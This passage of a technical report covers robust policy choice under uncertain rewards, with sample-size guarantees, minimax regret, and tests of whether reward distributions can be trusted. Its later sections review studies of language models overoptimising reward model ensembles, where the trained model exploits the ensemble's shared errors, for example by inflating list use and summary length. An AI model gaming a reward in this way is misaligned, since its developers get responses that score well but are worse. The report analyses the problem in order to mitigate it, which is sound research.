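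Samples can certify a percentile without any assumption about how bad the tail is, which is an advantage over CVaR. Suppose one reward function has probability 1 in 10,000 and a policy is worth −10 million under it. A thousand samples miss this reward function about 90% of the time, yet it lowers the CVaR over the worst 5% by about 20,000. It barely affects the 95th percentile. Turning a sample estimate of CVaR into a guarantee therefore requires a lower limit L on values.

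### Choosing a policy with the same samples

The formula also assumes that someone chose the policy before drawing the samples. Suppose there are 50 actions, and each is disastrous under 6% of reward functions, independently of the others. Each action is then safe with probability 0.94, which is below the required 0.95. A particular action has a 2.6% chance of showing no disaster in 59 samples, but there is a 73% chance that at least one of the 50 will show none. An agent that picks the action with the best record will therefore usually pick one that wrongly appears to meet the requirement.

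Brown and Niekum's method for improving a policy tends to underestimate the 99th percentile of the policy's loss. It starts with the policy that is best for the most likely reward function, and repeatedly makes the single change of action that most reduces the estimated percentile. In their example, the improved policy sensibly avoids red cells, whose reward the demonstration had left uncertain. But the final estimate is biased because it is the lowest of many estimates from the same samples. The simplest remedy is to estimate the percentile again with new samples from the posterior, which requires no new demonstrations.

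If the agent chooses from a short list, it can use more samples instead. With 50 actions, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most 50 times the chance for a single bound, so 135 samples are enough for 95% confidence in all 50. This method doesn't work for an agent that can randomise, because such an agent has infinitely many policies.

In 2008, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved a bound that covers this case. It applies to the linear programs for maximin and minimax regret over sampled rewards, where each sample adds one constraint: a value of at least t, or a regret of at most δ. The theorem concerns the probability that a new reward function from the same distribution would break the constraint. Let d be the number of quantities that the solver can vary freely, including t or δ. The chance that this probability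 exceeds 1 − η is at most

Σ C(N, i) (1 − η)ⁱ η^(N − i), with i running from 0 to d − 1

This is the earlier formula with d in place of k. If the policy is already fixed, only t or δ can vary, so d is 1 and 59 samples are again enough. In the running example, a mixture of P, M and R has two free probabilities besides t or δ, so d is 3 and the agent needs 124 samples.

The theorem works because only a few samples determine the solution. Campi and Garatti call a constraint a support constraint if removing it would change the solution, and there are at most d of them. In the running example, the mixture of R and M with a maximum regret of 27 depends only on r1 and r2, so removing r3 would not change it. The samples that don't affect the solution are evidence about how it will perform under new reward functions.

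This gives meaning to the number of samples, which seemed arbitrary in Inverse Reward Design. If the agent in the running example maximises its worst value over 124 independent samples, then with 95% confidence it will reach that value with probability at least 0.95. This is a percentile guarantee, and the agent gets it without solving the NP-hard percentile problem. Minimising the largest regret over the same samples gives the corresponding guarantee about loss.

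Larger problems need more samples. With 10 states and 5 actions, the 50 occupancy frequencies have to satisfy 10 equations, so 40 can vary freely and d is 41. The agent needs about 1,040 samples for the same guarantee. With 90 states and 10 actions, as in Regan and Boutilier's server problem, d is 811 and the agent needs about 17,000. If the reward depends on only eight features, however, a policy's value depends only on its eight feature totals, so d is at most 9 and 286 samples are enough for any number of states.

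Raising the confidence level takes few additional samples by comparison. With d = 10, going from 95% to 99.999% confidence increases the number of samples from 311 to 581. The best earlier bound required 1,344 samples for 99.999%.

The resulting policy can be more cautious than the percentile criterion requires. In the running example, 124 samples almost always include r2, so a maximin agent follows M and guarantees 10, although P reaches 20 with probability 0.95. *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2011) lets the solver discard some sampled constraints. This improves the objective but weakens the guarantee, so keeping the same guarantee requires a larger sample. If the solver discards the samples of r2, the agent returns to P, which could yield −1000.

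One can instead keep the cautious policy and find out more about it. *Randomized min-max optimization* (Carè, Garatti and Campi, 2011) examines all the sampled costs of the optimised solution and shows that, from the dth largest onwards, the formula for a policy fixed in advance still holds. With 1000 samples and d no larger than 39, the 39th largest loss of the minimax regret policy therefore bounds the 95th percentile of its regret with 95.7% confidence. Using the same samples to choose the policy and to bound its regret does not weaken this guarantee. The result does not cover Brown and Niekum's improvement method, which minimises the estimated percentile itself.

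Carè and colleagues illustrate the result by fitting ten coefficients to 3,000 observations to minimise the largest error. That error was 5.55, and the probability that a new observation's error exceeds it is at most 1.09%. About 96% of new observations have errors no larger than 4, and 90% have errors no larger than 3.01. All these statements hold together with 99.97% confidence. Carè and Campi (2015) stress in *Scenario min-max optimization and the risk of empirical costs* that such results need no samples beyond those used in the optimisation.

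### How bad the exceptions can be

None of these bounds limits the loss when a new reward function breaks the constraint. In *Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty*, Kanamori and Takeda (2010) derive such a limit by also assuming a minimum probability for the reward functions close to the worst one. A policy's value changes gradually with the reward function, so a policy that is terrible under one reward function is also bad under similar ones. Under their assumption, a severe violation would therefore come with many smaller ones, so a low probability of violation rules it out.

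The example has ten decision variables and an uncertain vector that lies within distance 1 of the origin. Moving the vector by some distance changes the constraint's value by at most that distance. The table shows the largest possible violation, with 99% confidence.

| Number of uncertain quantities | 2,083 samples | 18,779 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

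With 20 uncertain quantities, taking nine times as many samples hardly helps, because only a tiny share of the possible vectors are close to any given point. Reward functions often have far more than 20 uncertain entries. If the uncertain vector is unbounded, as with a normal distribution, the method bounds the violation only within a region that contains most of the probability.

Kanamori and Takeda also suggest testing the finished solution on a large new sample. This is fast because it requires no further optimisation, but a rare disaster that resembles nothing else is still hard to find. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, the test needs about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

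### When a robot has seen enough demonstrations

A robot that can bound its own loss can use that bound to decide when to stop asking for help. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) have the robot ask for a demonstration in the state where a chosen percentile of its loss is highest, and stop when that percentile is below a threshold in every state. In one task, the robot learns where to put a vase on a table. A person who places it in the centre may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table or above a cup, so the robot asks for a demonstration with a new arrangement of objects in which a wrong guess could lead to a high loss. In one grid experiment, a robot that asked about random states needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as the risk-aware robot to bring its worst loss below 0.01.

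Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how a robot can decide when it has seen enough demonstrations. They count the demonstrations as sufficient if, given what the robot has seen, its regret is below a threshold with probability at least η. To make the threshold easy to interpret, they divide the regret by the difference in value between the best policy and one that acts at random. A result of 0.3 means the robot gives up 30% of what the best policy gains over random behaviour. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change this ratio.

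The second measure is the percentage by which the robot improves on an existing policy. Its divisor is the existing policy's value, so adding a constant to the rewards changes the percentage, and a negative divisor reverses its sign.

In simulations, Trinh and colleagues compared the regret rule with two simpler ones. One stops when the robot's policy has not changed for several demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy correctly predicts demonstrations the robot has set aside. In a grid task and a driving task, the regret rule was nearly always right about whether the robot had learned enough, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the prediction rule. The unchanged-policy rule often stopped too early, because a policy can also stop changing when the demonstrations repeat the same information. Older theoretical bounds would have required about 65,000 demonstrations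 for a threshold of 0.5 and at least 1.6 million for 0.1.

Eleven people then taught the robot in the same two tasks, with a threshold of 0.3 and η = 0.95. The regret rule stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid task and 25% in the driving task, compared with 45% to 69% for the other rules. Participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

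The robot checks the bound after every demonstration and stops the first time the check passes. If the posterior is right, stopping this way does not affect the probability η, which already accounts for the demonstrations so far. But the 95% confidence applies to each check separately, so the chance that at least one check passes because of a lucky draw grows with the number of checks. Drawing a larger, fresh sample before the final decision would reduce this risk.

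Like the percentile, the rule also ignores the tail. In the running example, a robot that follows P has no regret under r1 or r3, and a normalised regret of 2.9 under r2. At η = 0.9 it would conclude that it has seen enough and never ask about the strange patch of floor. A robot that follows minimax regret would still have a reason to ask, because its maximum regret is 27. At η = 0.95, the allowance for sampling error would keep the first robot asking in about 96% of draws of 1000 samples, but only because the probability of r2 is exactly 0.05. To make the robot ask about disasters that have a one-in-a-thousand probability, the designer has to set η at 0.999 or higher, and each check then takes at least 2,995 samples.

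## Can the distribution over rewards be trusted?

The large samples in the last section don't correct errors in the distribution they are drawn from. If the posterior gives r2 a probability of 0.05, a million samples will include r2 about 50,000 times, even if 0.05 is wrong. Maximin and minimax regret don't need that probability, but someone still has to decide which reward functions belong in the set.

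### A change of six percentage points

Suppose a second analyst of the same vacuuming robot gives r2 a probability of 0.11 instead of 0.05, lowers the probability of r1 to 0.84, and leaves that of r3 at 0.05. The value of each policy under each reward function stays the same.

| | r2 has probability 0.05 | r2 has probability 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| P's guarantee at η = 0.9 | 100 | −1000 |
| R's guarantee at η = 0.9 | 80 | −20 |
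| M's guarantee at η = 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Percentile choice | P | M |
| Maximin choice | M | M |
| Minimax regret choice (pure policies) | R | R |
| Highest expected value | R, 71.75 | R, 65.75 |

P is now worth 100 with probability 0.84 and at least 20 with probability 0.89. Both probabilities are below 0.9, so the guarantee has to cover r2. The percentile criterion switches from P to M, while maximin and minimax regret give the same answers as before.

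P's guarantee drops to 20 when the probability of r2 exceeds 0.05, and to −1000 when it exceeds 0.10. The original table sets this probability at exactly 0.05, so any increase lowers the guarantee. Few people could justify choosing 0.05 over 0.11 for a floor pattern that nobody has seen before.

### Where the probabilities come from

The analyst chooses the prior, and data correct it only where they are relevant. In Inverse Reward Design, the training map had no lava, so the robot's beliefs about lava came entirely from the prior. The prior therefore matters most in unfamiliar situations, where a disaster is also most likely to go unnoticed.

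A posterior from demonstrations also depends on a model of the demonstrator. A common model assumes a person chooses each policy with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where a larger β means a more reliable person. Suppose the second analyst's robot sees the owner follow policy P by pushing an old vacuum cleaner straight across the strange patch. The table shows what the robot infers from this one observation.

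| Assumed β | Posterior probability of r2 | P's guarantee at η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the owner acts at random) | 0.11 | −1000 |
| 0.001 | 0.053 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.000007 | 100 |

The prior and the observation are the same in every row. The model may also be wrong in a way that no β can fix. It treats worse mistakes as less likely, but an owner who didn't notice the patch would have crossed it regardless of the damage.

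Finally, the prior may give the true reward function a probability of zero, and then nothing the robot observes can raise it. If there is a chance ε that the true reward function is outside the distribution, a percentile guarantee may hold with a probability of only (1 − ε)η, which is 0.855 for ε = 0.05 and η = 0.9. The bounds of maximin and minimax regret may also fail with probability ε.

### Where the edges of a set come from

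Someone also has to choose the limits of a reward set, and one extreme member can decide the result. Removing r2 switches maximin from M to P, as shown earlier. Minimax regret also depends on the values r2 assigns. R is worth −20 under r2 because it touches the edge of the patch. If the designer had estimated −81 instead, R's maximum regret would be 91, and M, with 90, would replace it among the pure policies, even if r2 had a probability of one in a million.

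Building the set from data makes its boundaries less arbitrary but reintroduces probability. In an earlier work also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010) guarantee a worst-case value only at a confidence level the designer chooses. The same is true of guarantees based on Iyengar's confidence regions.

A frequentist confidence region can still be built without a prior. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* covers both Bayesian and frequentist guarantees. A Bayesian set contains the truth with probability η given the data and a prior. A frequentist set comes from a procedure whose set contains the truth for at least a share η of possible datasets, whatever the truth is. This procedure does need a model of how the data arise. For transition probabilities this is a modest assumption, since the data are draws from the process itself. For rewards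 the data are usually human choices, so the model must again describe the demonstrator, and a wrong β distorts the set just as it distorts the posterior.

### Nested sets with probabilities

An analyst may know more than a set and less than a distribution. For this case, Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, propose a series of nested sets. Their method has four steps:

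1. List several sets of parameters, each containing the one before, and give each a minimum probability of containing the truth.
2. Admit every distribution that respects these minimum probabilities.
3. For each policy, find the admissible distribution that gives it the lowest expected value.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest expected value is highest.

With uncertain rewards, step 3 has a simple solution. Let α₁, α₂, … be the minimum probabilities, with the last equal to 1. The worst distribution puts probability α₁ on the worst reward function in the first set, α₂ − α₁ on the worst in the second set, and so on.

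The two analysts disagree about the exact probabilities, but both can accept that r1 has a probability of at least 0.80 and that r1 and r3 together have at least 0.85. The lowest expected value of R is then

0.80 × 80 + 0.05 × 15 + 0.15 × (−20) = 61.75

It is 10 for M and −69 for P. Both analysts can therefore accept R without settling their disagreement. If they could agree only that r2 has a probability of at most 0.15, R would score 9.75, slightly below M. If they could agree only on the list of reward functions, the method would be the same as maximin.

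Expected value depends only on the average reward function, so the problem reduces to ordinary maximin over the set of admissible averages. Xu and Mannor prove a similar reduction when transitions are also uncertain, and under mild conditions the computing time grows only polynomially.

Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, also allow sets that don't overlap, which suits an analyst who thinks the truth is near one of two very different possibilities. Their model can also include upper limits on the probabilities and constraints on averages. However, they assume that the parameters of different states are independent, which is often false for rewards, and they require the largest set to contain the truth with probability 1. Nested sets reduce the dependence on exact probabilities but don't protect against a reward function that nobody foresaw.

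### Guarding against nearby distributions

One can also start from a single reward distribution and guard against every distribution close to it. The simplest measure of closeness is how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If up to 0.06 may move, an event with a stated probability of 0.96 still has a probability of at least 0.90. Requiring a percentile guarantee at η = 0.9 under every such change is therefore the same as requiring the ordinary guarantee at η = 0.96. The second analyst moved 0.06 from r1 to r2, which is within this limit. At η = 0.96 the agent chooses M.

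Ruan and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which also depends on how far the probability moves. If policies are scored by expected value and distances between reward vectors are Euclidean, the worst distribution within a distance θ lowers a policy's score by θ times the Euclidean length of its occupancy vector. Like the penalty for independent normal rewards, this penalty favours policies that spread their occupancy over several actions.

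For the percentile criterion, they start from a normal distribution or another elliptical one and show that guarding against nearby distributions is the same as using a stricter η. An opponent can break a guarantee cheaply by taking reward functions for which the policy's value is just above y and moving them just below it. In the normal case, the agent replaces the multiplier z with a larger number x that solves

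x (Φ(x) − η) − φ(z) + φ(x) = θ

where φ is the normal density and θ is in standard deviations of the policy's value. The table applies this to the factory from the percentile section, with η = 0.9.

| θ | Equivalent η | x | Early repair | Late repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 8.72 | 6.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 8.35 | 5.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.986 | 2.21 | 7.79 | 3.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 2.75 | 7.25 | 1.02 |

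An average shift of one hundredth of a standard deviation is enough to raise the required η from 0.90 to 0.95, and nobody could tell from a few demonstrations whether a posterior is that accurate. Since each θ corresponds to one stricter η, Ruan and colleagues adjusted only η in their experiments. The result is a good reason to set η higher than one would with a trusted distribution, but it doesn't determine how much higher.

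The choice of distance also determines which errors the agent can guard against. Hahami and colleagues derive a formula for language models in which an opponent may change the distribution, subject to a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities change in relative terms. (This β is unrelated to the demonstrator's.) For policy P with β = 500, the opponent raises the probability of r2 from 0.05 to 0.32. But the divergence is infinite if the opponent gives any probability to a reward function that had none, so it can never do so. The Wasserstein distance lets probability move to new reward functions, with a penalty that grows with their distance from the old ones.

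### Ensembles of reward models

Much of the evidence on whether a learned reward distribution reflects real uncertainty comes from language models. If developers train a language model too hard against a reward model, its score keeps rising while its responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. As in the experiment with handwritten digits, an ensemble of separately trained reward models can serve as samples from the reward distribution.

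In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They compared the ensemble's average score with two cautious alternatives, its lowest score and its average minus a multiple of the variance. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the training preferences. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of these preferences to imitate human disagreement.

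Neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation when used to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, but the average did when the preferences were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preferences. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds and made five reward models from each. Within each model size and task, all 25 were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But on both tasks tested, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles whose members shared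 a pretraining run were less diverse and helped less. On one summarisation task, the highest-scoring sampled summary beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time when scored by a diverse ensemble, 87.3% with a less diverse one and 85.3% with a single reward model. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble was generally worse than combining the scores in other ways.

Even the members of diverse ensembles shared errors. About 8% of the answers in one assistant's preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length on one task, and on another they became short and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where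 all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

In this report's terms, the true reward function was outside the sampled rewards. No criterion solves that problem. If every sampled reward favours lists, then maximin, CVaR, the percentile criterion and minimax regret will all favour lists too. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the related result that, under averaging, an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that is best for the biased average.

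Studying the scores cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Each score is the response's true quality plus the model's error, so adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Disagreement among the models therefore measures only the errors they do not share.

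They also calculate how much averaging helps. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² (1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². In tests, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In a further test on school mathematics problems, five models together chose better answers than single models did on average, but no other rule for combining their scores, including taking the lowest, was clearly better than a plain average. This test could not have detected small differences, because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

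### Newer objectives for learned rewards

Later methods change the objective or the way they represent uncertainty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still gives each response the lowest of several reward estimates, but first subtracts a baseline from each. Without the baseline, the lowest estimate would depend on arbitrary zero points, as in Inverse Reward Design. Hahami and colleagues describe a 2024 method in which Dorka trains a model to predict a distribution of rewards, then optimises the lower quantiles of that distribution. Hahami and colleagues warn that such methods are only as informative as the distribution. With five ensemble members, even the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%.

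*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* found that ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. The paper proves that a variance penalty makes a language model less likely to end up worse than it started. In a simulated choice among three responses, the penalty cut this risk from 39% to 0.15%. But the proof assumes that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus independent, zero-mean noise, which rules out the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

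Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply minimax regret instead. They allow any distribution within a distance δ of a single learned reward model. Only the average reward matters, so for each prompt this amounts to a reward set: all score vectors whose differences from the learned scores add up to at most δ. If the language model gives response i a probability πᵢ and its learned score is rᵢ, the maximum regret is

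δ + max over i of (rᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢrᵢ

The opponent spends the whole of δ on one response, namely one with a high score that the language model seldom gives.

Suppose two responses have scores of 1 and 0, and δ is 2. Minimax regret gives the first a probability of 0.75, for a maximum regret of 0.75. Maximin gives each a probability of 0.5, as if the scores contained no information, and has a maximum regret of 1.5. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the regret method reached a peak score of 1.43 on a separate gold reward model, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training methods and 0.79 for the worst-case value method. This is good evidence for using regret instead of worst-case value when the reward set is wide. It doesn't show that anyone can estimate the uncertainty, because the designers choose δ, although in the best version δ changes as the language model moves away from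 its starting point.

### Testing the distribution

*RewardUQ* (2026) checks reward distributions directly. It tests several ways of attaching confidence bounds to reward models, including ensembles, on preferences that the models had not seen. The predicted probabilities were within about 0.1 of the observed frequencies on average, and the bounds were rarely too narrow. Even uselessly wide bounds would pass the check for narrowness, so the paper also scores how often a model is confident and right. No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. However, the test used fixed responses, whereas overoptimisation occurs on responses that a language model has learned to produce because they score well.

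A test that could settle whether to trust a reward distribution would compare the sampled rewards with rewards that people learn later:

1. Fix the reward distribution, and use it to choose a policy and calculate its guarantee y.
2. Collect new judgements of what this policy does, and estimate a reward function from them.
3. Check whether the policy's value under the later reward function reaches y, and record the share of sampled rewards that had predicted a lower value.
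4. Repeat this for many tasks.

If the distribution is right and η is 0.9, the policy should reach y in at least 90% of tasks, and the recorded shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the sampled rewards have an error in common that the policy exploits, the shares will cluster near zero. With 100 tasks and an exact 90% guarantee, the number of successes should fall between 84 and 96 about 95% of the time, so 70 successes would be strong evidence against the distribution. Coste and colleagues measured the later value but did not check it against predicted percentiles. *RewardUQ* checked predictions, but not on an optimised policy.

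The later rewards must share a scale and zero point with the sampled ones, and they also contain errors. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in a single later standard cannot be distinguished from an error that all the reward models share. Two standards can separate these effects, but only if their errors are unrelated. When Afrin and Shihab used two learned reward models as standards, the rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For open-ended tasks, the later rewards should therefore come from people or checkable outcomes.

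The same test applies to reward sets. A single value below the maximin guarantee, or a single regret above the minimax regret bound, would show that the set was too small. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a hundred tasks without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 3%. That is enough to check a guarantee at η = 0.9, but not to determine whether a disaster like r2 has a probability of one in a hundred or one in a thousand.
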